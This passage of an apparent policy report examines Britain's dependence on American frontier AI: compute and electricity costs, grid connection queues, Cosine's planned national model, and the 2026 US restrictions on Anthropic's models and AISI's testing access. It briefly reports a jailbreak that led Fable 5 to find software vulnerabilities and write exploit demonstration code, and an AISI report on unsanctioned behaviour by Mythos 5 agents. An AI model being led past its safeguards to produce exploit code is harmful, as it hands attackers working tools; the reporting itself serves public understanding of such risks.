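This comparison is too harsh, because OpenAI also has about a billion users to serve, and only about half of its compute in 2025 went on research and training. A single training run costs far less than $50 billion. Running the 200,000 H100s in the Mythos estimate for three months would take about 440 million chip-hours. Assuming Britain could rent the chips at $3 an hour each, the run would cost $1.3 billion, or about £1 billion. The British state spends more than that every day, so money alone does not rule out one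 very large run.

But a final training run is only a small part of what a frontier laboratory pays for. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a laboratory wants to be sure its method is right before it commits to an expensive run. A British team that could pay only for the final run would be risking £1 billion on a method it had never tested at scale. It would also need to rent the compute. Five American companies hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, so Britain would be relying on American companies for its attempt to stop depending on America.

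Britain could buy the chips instead of renting them. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, including buildings and cooling. At that price, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would cost $6.4 billion (£4.8 billion), excluding electricity. That is more than four times the Hardware Plan and about a quarter of what a group of technology executives asked for in September. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the executives want at least £20 billion over five years, partly as public investment and partly as purchase guarantees and co-investment.

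£20 billion could buy a cluster of that size and several years of staff and experiments, so it is the first figure in the British debate large enough for a serious attempt. But the executives also want it to cover power, networks and computing for the government, the armed forces and universities, as well as British models. Spread over five years, it is £4 billion a year, about a ninth of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. Some of the signatories, including Cosine, which is training a national model, and HPE, which built Isambard-AI, would also expect to be paid from it, so they are not neutral judges of how much Britain should spend.

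### Is Lumen Sovereign a frontier model?

Lumen Sovereign, Cosine's planned model for Isambard-AI, is the most concrete British attempt so far. In June, Cosine intended to build it from scratch, rather than from another company's open-weight model, and to have customers using it by the end of 2026 (The Next Web, *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*). The training data includes Cosine's own datasets on more than 30 kinds of regulated work. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large firms have signed memoranda of understanding to help design the model, but these do not oblige them to buy it. Vodafone joined them in July. In September, the Welsh Government agreed to provide data and expertise to improve the model's Welsh (Stubbs, 2026, *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*).

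Banks and defence companies need something like this because they are often not allowed to send their most sensitive data to an American server. According to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*, Cosine's model should be able to run inside the customer's own network, even one with no outside connection. These customers cannot choose the best American model, so they will compare Lumen Sovereign with open-weight models that they can also run themselves, which are much easier for Cosine to compete with.

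Cosine's model still wouldn't count as a frontier model. If Cosine received the Sovereign AI fund's maximum of a million chip-hours, its training run will be hundreds of times smaller than Grok 4's. Cosine shares Isambard-AI with many other users. Even if it had the whole machine from April, when the programme chose it, until the end of December, it could reach only about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit figure is less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and about 7 per cent of the estimate for Mythos 5.

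Cosine is also tiny. By June it had raised $8 million, which would have paid fewer than three of OpenAI's London staff in 2025. The Next Web reports that its coding models have beaten those of OpenAI and Anthropic on independent tests for two years running, and that they handle old programming languages, such as COBOL, that banks still rely on. This is good evidence that Cosine can specialise a model, but weaker evidence that it can build one from scratch, because Genie, its well-known 2024 coding model, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Cosine had trained further.

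Lumen Sovereign better fits the word "sovereign", although Isambard-AI runs on American chips. The US government could stop Nvidia from selling Britain replacements, but the chips already in Bristol would keep working and Cosine would keep the finished weights. British customers would therefore lose future improvements before they lost the model.

### Matching the leaders or following them

A model can be useful without being at the frontier, and building one that follows the leaders takes much less computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that the final training of V3, its 2024 model, took 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 was close to the best American models of the time. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, could supply that many hours in three weeks. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it suggests that a good British team could train a very capable model on Britain's existing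 hardware, especially with the methods others have published since.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to quality. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A British model that reached today's frontier a year late could therefore be affordable to run across the whole public sector.

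Staying only months behind is the hard part, because Britain would have to catch up again every year. At twentyfold growth over five years, the AIRR grows about 1.8-fold a year, while frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. On those trends, a model that uses a fixed share of the AIRR would fall further behind each year unless better methods made up the difference. Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders, but with far more hardware than Britain has. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of many, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 15 times the computing power of Isambard-AI.

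Private data centres could change this. DSIT wants several British sites able to draw at least 500 megawatts each by 2030, which would be enough for a training run the size of Mythos's if the grid can supply them. But their owners will mostly want to rent them to the companies that pay best, which are American. To use one for a national model, such as the one the Alan Turing Institute has proposed, the government would have to outbid those companies or reserve capacity before construction starts.

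Britain could also further train an open-weight model, which needs far less compute than training one from scratch. This is the obvious place to start for a fallback model, a less capable system under national control that Britain keeps ready in case it loses access to the American ones. But Britain would rely on foreign companies to keep publishing good weights, and the best open weights are currently Chinese. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, another signatory of the £20 billion letter, told SC Media UK that a business using such methods may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Operational sovereignty might be enough for a hospital or a tax office during a dispute with Washington.

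How much Britain would give up in a treaty therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would barely constrain it for several years, because none of its public machines could do one that large in a reasonable time. A ban above 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, would forbid many of the useful, second-rank models that Britain can realistically build, including the fallback it would want if the other side stopped honouring the deal. Isambard-AI could pass that level in under two months, and the AIRR of 2030 in about three days.

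## Do electricity prices and the grid rule out large British data centres?

British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, and a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. A government that badly wanted a large training site could afford the prices. The wait is a more serious obstacle, because a connection in the 2030s would come too late to help Britain match the frontier models of 2028.

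### Why British electricity is dear

On the wholesale market, the most expensive power station that the grid needs at any moment sets the price for all the electricity sold. If wind and nuclear power cover 99 per cent of demand and a gas-fired station covers the rest, buyers pay the gas-fired station's price for all of it. Gas often sets the price in Britain, where it generated 30 per cent of electricity in 2024, against 16 per cent in Germany and 3 per cent in France, according to Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity*. Most new wind and solar farms have contracts that guarantee them a fixed price, which reduces this effect. In April 2026 the government announced further measures to weaken the link between gas and electricity prices, according to the Institute for Government.

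Customers also pay for the network, including new power lines and balancing supply and demand, and they pay policy levies. The LSE counts seven levies on each unit of electricity from April 2026. Four support renewable or nuclear power. Another funds discounts for heavy industry, so businesses that do not qualify for the discounts help to pay for them.

Commentators disagree about how much gas is to blame for Britain's electricity prices. Evans (2026), in *Revealed*, attributes nearly 90 per cent of the rise in household electricity bills since 2020 to wholesale costs driven by gas. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues in *We're number one in unaffordable electricity* that gas cannot explain why electricity costs more in Britain than in France or Germany, because gas costs less in Britain. But the price of gas matters less in a country like France, where gas-fired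 power stations seldom set the electricity price. Levies and network charges could also account for much of the gap between countries even if gas caused most of the rise in British bills.

Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025) reports that British industrial electricity prices in 2024, the latest year in the official comparison, were the highest of any International Energy Agency member with figures available. An earlier edition of that comparison put the British price at 25.85p per kilowatt-hour, or about £259 per megawatt-hour (MWh). That was roughly four times the American price, while prices in Norway, Sweden and Finland were all below £100 per MWh. Deloitte puts British industrial prices in 2023 about 50 per cent above French and German ones. PwC's *Powered up or priced out* (2026) reports that British wholesale prices were still more than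 30 per cent above the EU median in May 2026.

These averages overstate what a large data centre would pay. Businesses negotiate their own contracts. The research foundation Nesta finds that the largest manufacturers paid about 12p per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while small ones paid over 25p. About 500 heavy industrial firms, such as steelmakers, also get state relief.

| Customer | Price per MWh | Source |
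|---|---|---|
| British industry, average | £259 | Institute of Economic Affairs |
| American industry, average | about £65 | Institute of Economic Affairs |
| Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish industry, average | under £100 | Institute of Economic Affairs |
| Largest British manufacturers, 2025 | about £120 | Nesta |
| British heavy industry with state relief, from 2026 | £86 | Nesta |
| French equivalent | £69 | Nesta |
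| German equivalent | £60 | Nesta |

### Is price or delay the tighter limit?

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 million MWh of electricity, so a price difference of £50 per MWh would cost it about £440 million a year. The largest British manufacturers pay £120 per MWh, which is £55 above the American average, so £50 is a fair guess at the gap between Britain and the United States for a large user.

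The site itself would cost far more than the extra electricity. *Curate* (2026), by the energy regulator Ofgem, puts the average cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt, or £9.5 billion for a gigawatt. That figure probably excludes most of the chips. *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026) reports that developers expect to spend £2.5 billion on the first 100 megawatts of a new site at Drax, in Yorkshire. At that rate a gigawatt would cost £25 billion, close to the roughly £27 billion that Colossus 2 in Memphis cost with its chips. Spread over a five-year life, £25 billion is £5 billion a year, and the higher price of electricity would add about 9 per cent to that.

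The extra electricity cost is smaller still for a single national training run. The 200,000 H100 chips in the outside estimate for Mythos would draw about 280 megawatts, including cooling. Over three months, a price gap of £50 per megawatt-hour would add about £31 million to the electricity bill, compared with roughly £1 billion to rent the chips.

The government could also close the gap with a subsidy. Its relief for heavy industry is worth £65 to £87 per MWh, according to the UK government's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme*. Giving the same relief to a one-gigawatt data centre would cost £570 million to £760 million a year, more than the government's estimate of £420 million a year for all 500 or so firms in the scheme. Other customers would pay for the data centre's relief through their bills.

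Delay appears to cost a data centre's landlord little compared with the electricity price gap. Ofgem modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre and estimated that it would be worth £210 million to its developer if it connected in 2029, £163 million in 2032 and £127 million in 2035. For a site ten times the size, a delay from 2029 to 2032 would cost £470 million, about the same as a single year of the £50 price gap.

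But Ofgem's model assumes that the site will earn the same rent, after inflation, whenever it opens. A landlord can reasonably assume this, but a laboratory trying to keep up with others can't. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be 125 times larger after three years, so a site big enough to match the leaders in 2029 would be far too small by 2032. High prices are therefore more likely to put off a company that can build anywhere, while a British government that wants its own frontier model is limited more by delay than by price.

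### The queue for the grid

A developer must first secure rights to land, then apply for a connection. It applies to the local network company or, for the largest sites, to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and balances the grid. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. The developer then receives an offer with a connection date and a list of works, accepts it and puts up financial security for the cost. While the network company does the works, the developer still has to obtain planning permission, funding and a customer. The works can include new substations or long stretches of power line, which is why connection dates can be so distant.

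The queue for these connections tripled in seven months, from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025. Data centres account for about 73 gigawatts of that, across some 315 projects. Great Britain's peak demand is only 45 gigawatts, and about 2 gigawatts of data centres are connected today, according to Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*.

Much of this demand is not real. Building every data centre in the queue would cost about £693 billion, or 23 per cent of Britain's annual output. Applying costs little, and land with a grid connection and planning permission is worth far more than land without them. Ofgem describes developers who hold several places in the queue and need to sell only one or two to make a good return. Other developers asked to connect a battery and then changed the request to a data centre, and these changed requests account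 for at least 9 gigawatts. Network companies have to plan for all these projects, which is a problem for the serious ones.

NESO has already reformed the grid connection queue for power stations, which must now be needed as well as ready to build. According to New Energy World, the network companies brought forward 7.8 gigawatts of projects by an average of six years. Data centres only had to be ready to build. Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026) reports that some projects faced waits of up to eight years in February 2026.

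In July, Ofgem proposed that developers of data centres larger than 40 megawatts pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. For a one-gigawatt site, that would be about £240 million to £710 million. Developers would get the money back on connection and lose it if they withdrew. They would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer and had ordered their electrical equipment. This should drive many speculators out of the queue, since even the lowest deposit is several times the fees that Ofgem found in Spain and Texas. But Ofgem had not yet adopted the fee in late November, and even with a shorter queue, substations would still have to be built.

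A national laboratory might be able to jump the queue for a grid connection. In March the government consulted on using new legal powers to choose strategically important projects and connect them sooner, and a state-backed training site would be an obvious candidate. It would probably get power well before a private site of the same size, though it would still have to wait for any new lines it needed.

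So far the government has not managed this for the country's best-known AI site. The data centre builder Nscale planned Britain's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as its main customer. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 after learning that the site might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). Price was probably not the reason, since Microsoft can afford British electricity and knew what it cost when it signed up.

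### AI Growth Zones and Stargate UK

The government has responded with AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning, priority for grid connections and cheaper power. By early 2026 ministers had named at least five: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The government wants its 500-megawatt sites to be in these zones. The discounts, due to start in 2027, are largest where they would draw data centres towards surplus wind power: up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The full Scottish discount would close roughly half of the £50 per MWh price gap with the United States and save a one-gigawatt site about £210 million a year.

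The zones can't have added much capacity yet. Ministers named the first in January 2025, and a large data centre takes about two years to build even after the power is available. Most of the 2 gigawatts of capacity now connected must predate the zones, and much of it is used for ordinary office and internet computing.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nscale and Nvidia that was to be based in the North East zone. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, at several sites including Cobalt Park near Newcastle. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

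Energy costs alone are a poor explanation for OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the first 8,000 chips would have drawn 16 megawatts, so a price gap of £50 per megawatt-hour would have added about £7 million a year. For all 31,000 chips, the extra cost would have been £27 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. Regulation may have mattered more. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* says the complaint was mainly about copyright, as Britain was still deciding what AI companies may use for training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) links the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit its spending before listing its shares.

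OpenAI may never have been very committed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reports the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. OpenAI was also not obliged to rent any chips, because it had only said it would "explore" doing so. Stargate UK is therefore weaker evidence than Loughton that the power system stops large projects, but it does show that Britain cannot count on an American tenant to pay for its AI infrastructure.

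### Ways round the grid

A data centre can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by being built where a strong one already exists. Drax, Britain's largest power station, has a 4-gigawatt connection, and its owner wants to build a campus there worth more than £20 billion with Brookfield, a Canadian investor, and Radiant, a computing company (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*). The plan still needs approvals and a tenant. If the government became that tenant, it would have a large site outside Washington's direct control, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers, because Drax mostly burns wood pellets from North America. A site with its own gas turbines would also depend on imports, because Britain buys much of its gas from abroad. Even if such a site avoided some network charges, it would still be exposed to gas prices.

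Small nuclear reactors would do more for independence. Rolls-Royce SMR, the government's chosen supplier, has a British design that produces about 470 megawatts, so two reactors would supply nearly all the power for a one-gigawatt site. Nuclear fuel is also easy to stockpile. But the first reactors, at Wylfa in the North Wales growth zone, are not due until the mid-2030s, no sooner than the grid could supply Loughton.

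On windy days, NESO pays Scottish wind farms to switch off because the lines to England are full. A data centre north of the bottleneck could use that electricity, but it would not automatically get it cheaply. Britain has a single wholesale price, which ministers decided in 2025 to keep, so the growth zones need a discount. New offshore wind is not especially cheap either. Nesta puts the price in the latest government auction at about £91 per MWh.

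Training only when the wind blows would not make sense either. If a one-gigawatt site contains £15 billion of chips that last five years, the chips lose about £340 of value for every MWh the site could use, whether or not it runs. Switching them off would waste that £340 to save £120 of electricity. A Scottish site would therefore need a firm grid connection like any other, though its location might let it connect sooner. For sovereignty, its advantage is that it would use domestic energy that no foreign government can cut off.

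Training abroad may be the quickest way to get cheap power. A British-owned company could rent or build a site in Norway or Sweden, and Nscale already develops data centres in northern Norway. After training, the company could copy the weights to Britain and run the model there on much less power. The host country could interrupt the next training run but could not take back a finished model, which limits the risk of relying on a friendly host. However, the chips would still be American, and the US government can restrict their export to Norway as easily as to Britain.

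The kind of treaty that Britain might be asked to sign could also stop it from training abroad. If Norway promised to allow no frontier training on its territory, a British laboratory there would have to stop, even if Britain had refused to sign. If Britain signed and later withdrew, it would immediately need somewhere to train, and a new site at home could wait eight years for a grid connection. To keep withdrawal a real possibility, Britain would have to keep a large data centre running while the treaty bound it, perhaps for inference or smaller models that the treaty allowed.

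## What happened when Washington restricted British access in 2026?

Britain relies on American companies for frontier models, and the US government restricted its access twice in 2026. In June it barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. For 19 days, the British public could not use the one that had been available to it. In September the US government asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. It dropped that request by 11 October, too late for AISI to test one of the models before release. Britain's status as an ally did not protect it from the June ban, but may have helped end the September request.

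### The June ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

At 5.21 pm in Washington on the Friday (10.21 pm in London), Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Read literally, the order would have cut off a British engineer in San Francisco but not an American in London. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working, according to Anthropic's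 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Washington used an export control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order's concern with "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American security, a phrase that comes from a 2018 export control law. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered people as well as places. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model. Anthropic complied even though export specialists, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, doubted for this reason that the department could lawfully impose the ban.

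The order cited national security without giving details. The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code.

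Anthropic did not object to governments blocking unsafe models, but it wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law. It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

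The June ban also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. *Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that a federal judge found the government's measures in that dispute looked designed to punish the company. If the ban was part of the same dispute, Britain could protect itself by buying from several American companies.

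That would offer less protection than it seems. Within two weeks the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and released the model on 26 June to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. It said it expected wider availability within weeks and did not want this kind of process to become normal.

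### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was due to see Donald Trump at the G7 summit in France the following week. Over the weekend his officials lobbied the White House to exempt Britain. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of the talks as saying "There is an effort to seek an exemption". Another unnamed source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one.

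All of this rests on anonymous briefing, and the British government disputed part of it. *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investment website, reports that the government denied Starmer had sought an exemption. Both accounts could be true if officials asked and Starmer did not. Britain got no exemption, and Narayan complained publicly that a decision taken in another country had cut everyone in Britain off from the world's most advanced AI.

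City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gives the best explanation for the refusal. The Americans reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while they assessed the danger, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Officials indicated that they would rather lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies. On that account, the ban on foreigners was a way to force a recall, and a British exemption would have undermined it.

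NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lost their access to Mythos without notice, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards. AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which gave Britain a claim that most allies lacked, but it made no visible difference.

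### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department approved it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all American. The department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and British users had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

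Britain's access to Mythos 5 is less clear. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington to extend access to Glasswing's international members and gave no date for doing so. AISI evidently had access to the model at some point, because by September it had published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 agents.

Anthropic had to make changes to get the ban lifted. It worked with the US government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, in Britain and elsewhere. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of compute. It made no similar promises to Britain,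 which got Fable 5 back on terms that Washington and Anthropic had agreed between themselves.

### Lists of approved customers

Over the summer the White House apparently extended this control to the most powerful cybersecurity models. Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for their lists of participants under a programme called Gold Eagle. If the report is right, a British bank that wants the strongest tool for defending its network needs consent from American officials as well as from Anthropic.

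A White House official denied it, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. The official pointed to an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies may examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so a foreign government can't tell in advance which models the scheme will delay.

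A company that has seen its rival lose a product overnight will hesitate to ignore advice about its customer list, even if the official is right about the formal position. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

In August the administration met technology companies to settle how the reviews would work. The reviews were to cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A British fallback model built from an open-weight model would therefore not have to wait for a review.

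### AISI loses its early look

AISI depends on pre-deployment access, which lets an outside tester examine a model before its release. Sandle reported that Narayan told Reuters in early August that the institute had this access to almost every frontier model, under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Later that month, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

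Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. The company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, and it did give the model to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

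The probable reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, and aimed to secure American systems before the models were shared with partners. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished testing the model when AISI began.

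Sources differ on whether the White House asked or ordered companies to stop sharing models with British testers. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and most other reports call it a request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Butcher was summarising a Telegraph article, and Reuters used "requested" in its own summary of that article, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). "Request" is better supported, because Politico spoke to an administration official and no report identifies a legal instrument like the one used in June. The difference may have been small for Anthropic, since the government can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily, as RUSI had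 observed after the June ban.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. That is plausible, but Washington was also changing its broader approach to AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents. It is unclear whether AISI now tests new models alongside the American agencies or only after them.

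*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the usual figure of 17 days for the interruption, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public. It could still study the model afterwards, but it could not warn anyone about a flaw before the release.

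### Has access held since October?

The restored access seems to have held, though the evidence is general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored on 17 November, but warned that AISI could not take it for granted. In the parliamentary answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office said that AISI tests the most capable models before their release. No new restriction had come to light by then. But the answer doesn't show which of the autumn's models AISI received, or how much time it had with each.

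AISI still has no legal power to demand a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report MPs published on 18 November, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules.

A British law requiring companies to show their models to AISI would have been more useful against the White House's informal request in September than against the formal American order in June. It would have given a company a good reason to turn down the request. The order would have forced the company to break one country's law or the other's, and a company based in San Francisco would almost certainly have obeyed Washington and, if necessary, stopped selling the model in Britain.

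### Public access and testing access

| Model | What Britain lost | Who decided | Length of gap | Treatment of allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Use by the public, companies and government | US Commerce Department, by order; Anthropic extended it to everyone | 19 days | No exemption; access returned worldwide at once |
| Mythos 5 | Use by selected organisations | US Commerce Department, by order | 14 days for the first American users; unclear for British ones | American organisations first |
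| GPT-5.6 | Use at launch, except for any British customers on the approved list | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI expected weeks | Names of approved customers not public |
| Mythos 5.1 | Testing by AISI before release | Anthropic, apparently at the White House's request | At least 40 days | American testers first; reversal followed British lobbying |

Reliability of access, the chance that a dependent state can use another state's models when it needs them, therefore differs between the public and AISI. Anthropic loses revenue every day that a model is off sale, so in June it had a strong reason to give Washington whatever would end the ban. A company loses little or no direct revenue when AISI's testing stops. In September Anthropic complied quietly, and its omission of AISI became known only through the press.

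On the other hand, testing access may be easier for a minister to win back. In June Britain was asking for an exception that would have defeated the purpose of the American policy. In the autumn it wanted a small, expert body to see models that American agencies were already examining, so Washington had little to lose by agreeing. That may well be why British lobbying worked, but it would be a mistake to expect the same result when the United States has more at stake.

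### How reassuring is a quick return?

A reassuring interpretation is that the system corrected itself, since Washington lifted the June ban in less than three weeks and dropped the September request soon after it became public. Throughout June, British users could still use older Anthropic models and other companies' models. The immediate harm was probably small. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it.

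Britain was partly lucky in how the June ban worked. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so Americans lost the models too, and they complained loudly. More than 80 security specialists, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter against the restrictions. Companies now have a reason to fix that problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once such controls exist, the US government could cut off foreigners without affecting its own citizens, and it would face much less pressure to relent.

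A cut-off could also come at a worse moment, such as during an attack on the power grid, when 19 days without the best defensive tool could be a disaster. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that both attackers and defenders of computer networks increasingly rely on frontier AI. The return of Mythos 5 in June suggests that American defenders would get their tools back first.

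Repeated short bans would do a different kind of damage, because British companies that build products on American models would always be behind their competitors (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). An American rival with uninterrupted access could launch first and keep the customers.

The Cabinet Office has been studying what a cut-off would cost Britain, but has apparently published no result. A rough calculation suggests the cost will rise quickly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee estimates, from OECD figures, that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, leaving the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Losing all of those gains for 19 days would cost about £2 billion after one year of growth and £21 billion after ten. These estimates are high because they assume the fastest growth in the OECD's range and the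 loss of every AI system, whereas the June ban removed only two models. They may still be too low for a complete cut-off, since a firm that has reorganised its work around AI can't go back to its old methods overnight.

The quick return of access is good evidence that Washington did not want to keep Britain out in 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in a future dispute if it did want to. Better contracts with the companies would not solve this problem. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its British customers and the US government would not let it, so a company's guarantee of access would be useful only if the US government gave one too.

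## What followed when Britain gave up its own missiles, aircraft and rockets?

Britain has won a guarantee of supply from the US government before. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide the missiles for Britain's nuclear submarines, and an amended version of that agreement is still in force. But Britain got the agreement only after the United States had cancelled the missile it first offered. Between 1960 and 1971, British governments gave up a ballistic missile, a bomber and a satellite launcher, each time expecting to buy an American alternative.

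### Blue Streak and the promise of Skybolt

In 1955, Britain began serious design work on Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that could carry a hydrogen bomb as far as Moscow. *A Vertical Empire* (Hill, 2012), a history of British rocketry, says that reaching Moscow was the test for any British nuclear weapon. Soviet air defences were making the V-bombers, the jets that then carried Britain's nuclear weapons, more vulnerable. But Blue Streak needed an underground silo to survive a first strike, and the silo was expensive and gave the Soviet Union a fixed target.

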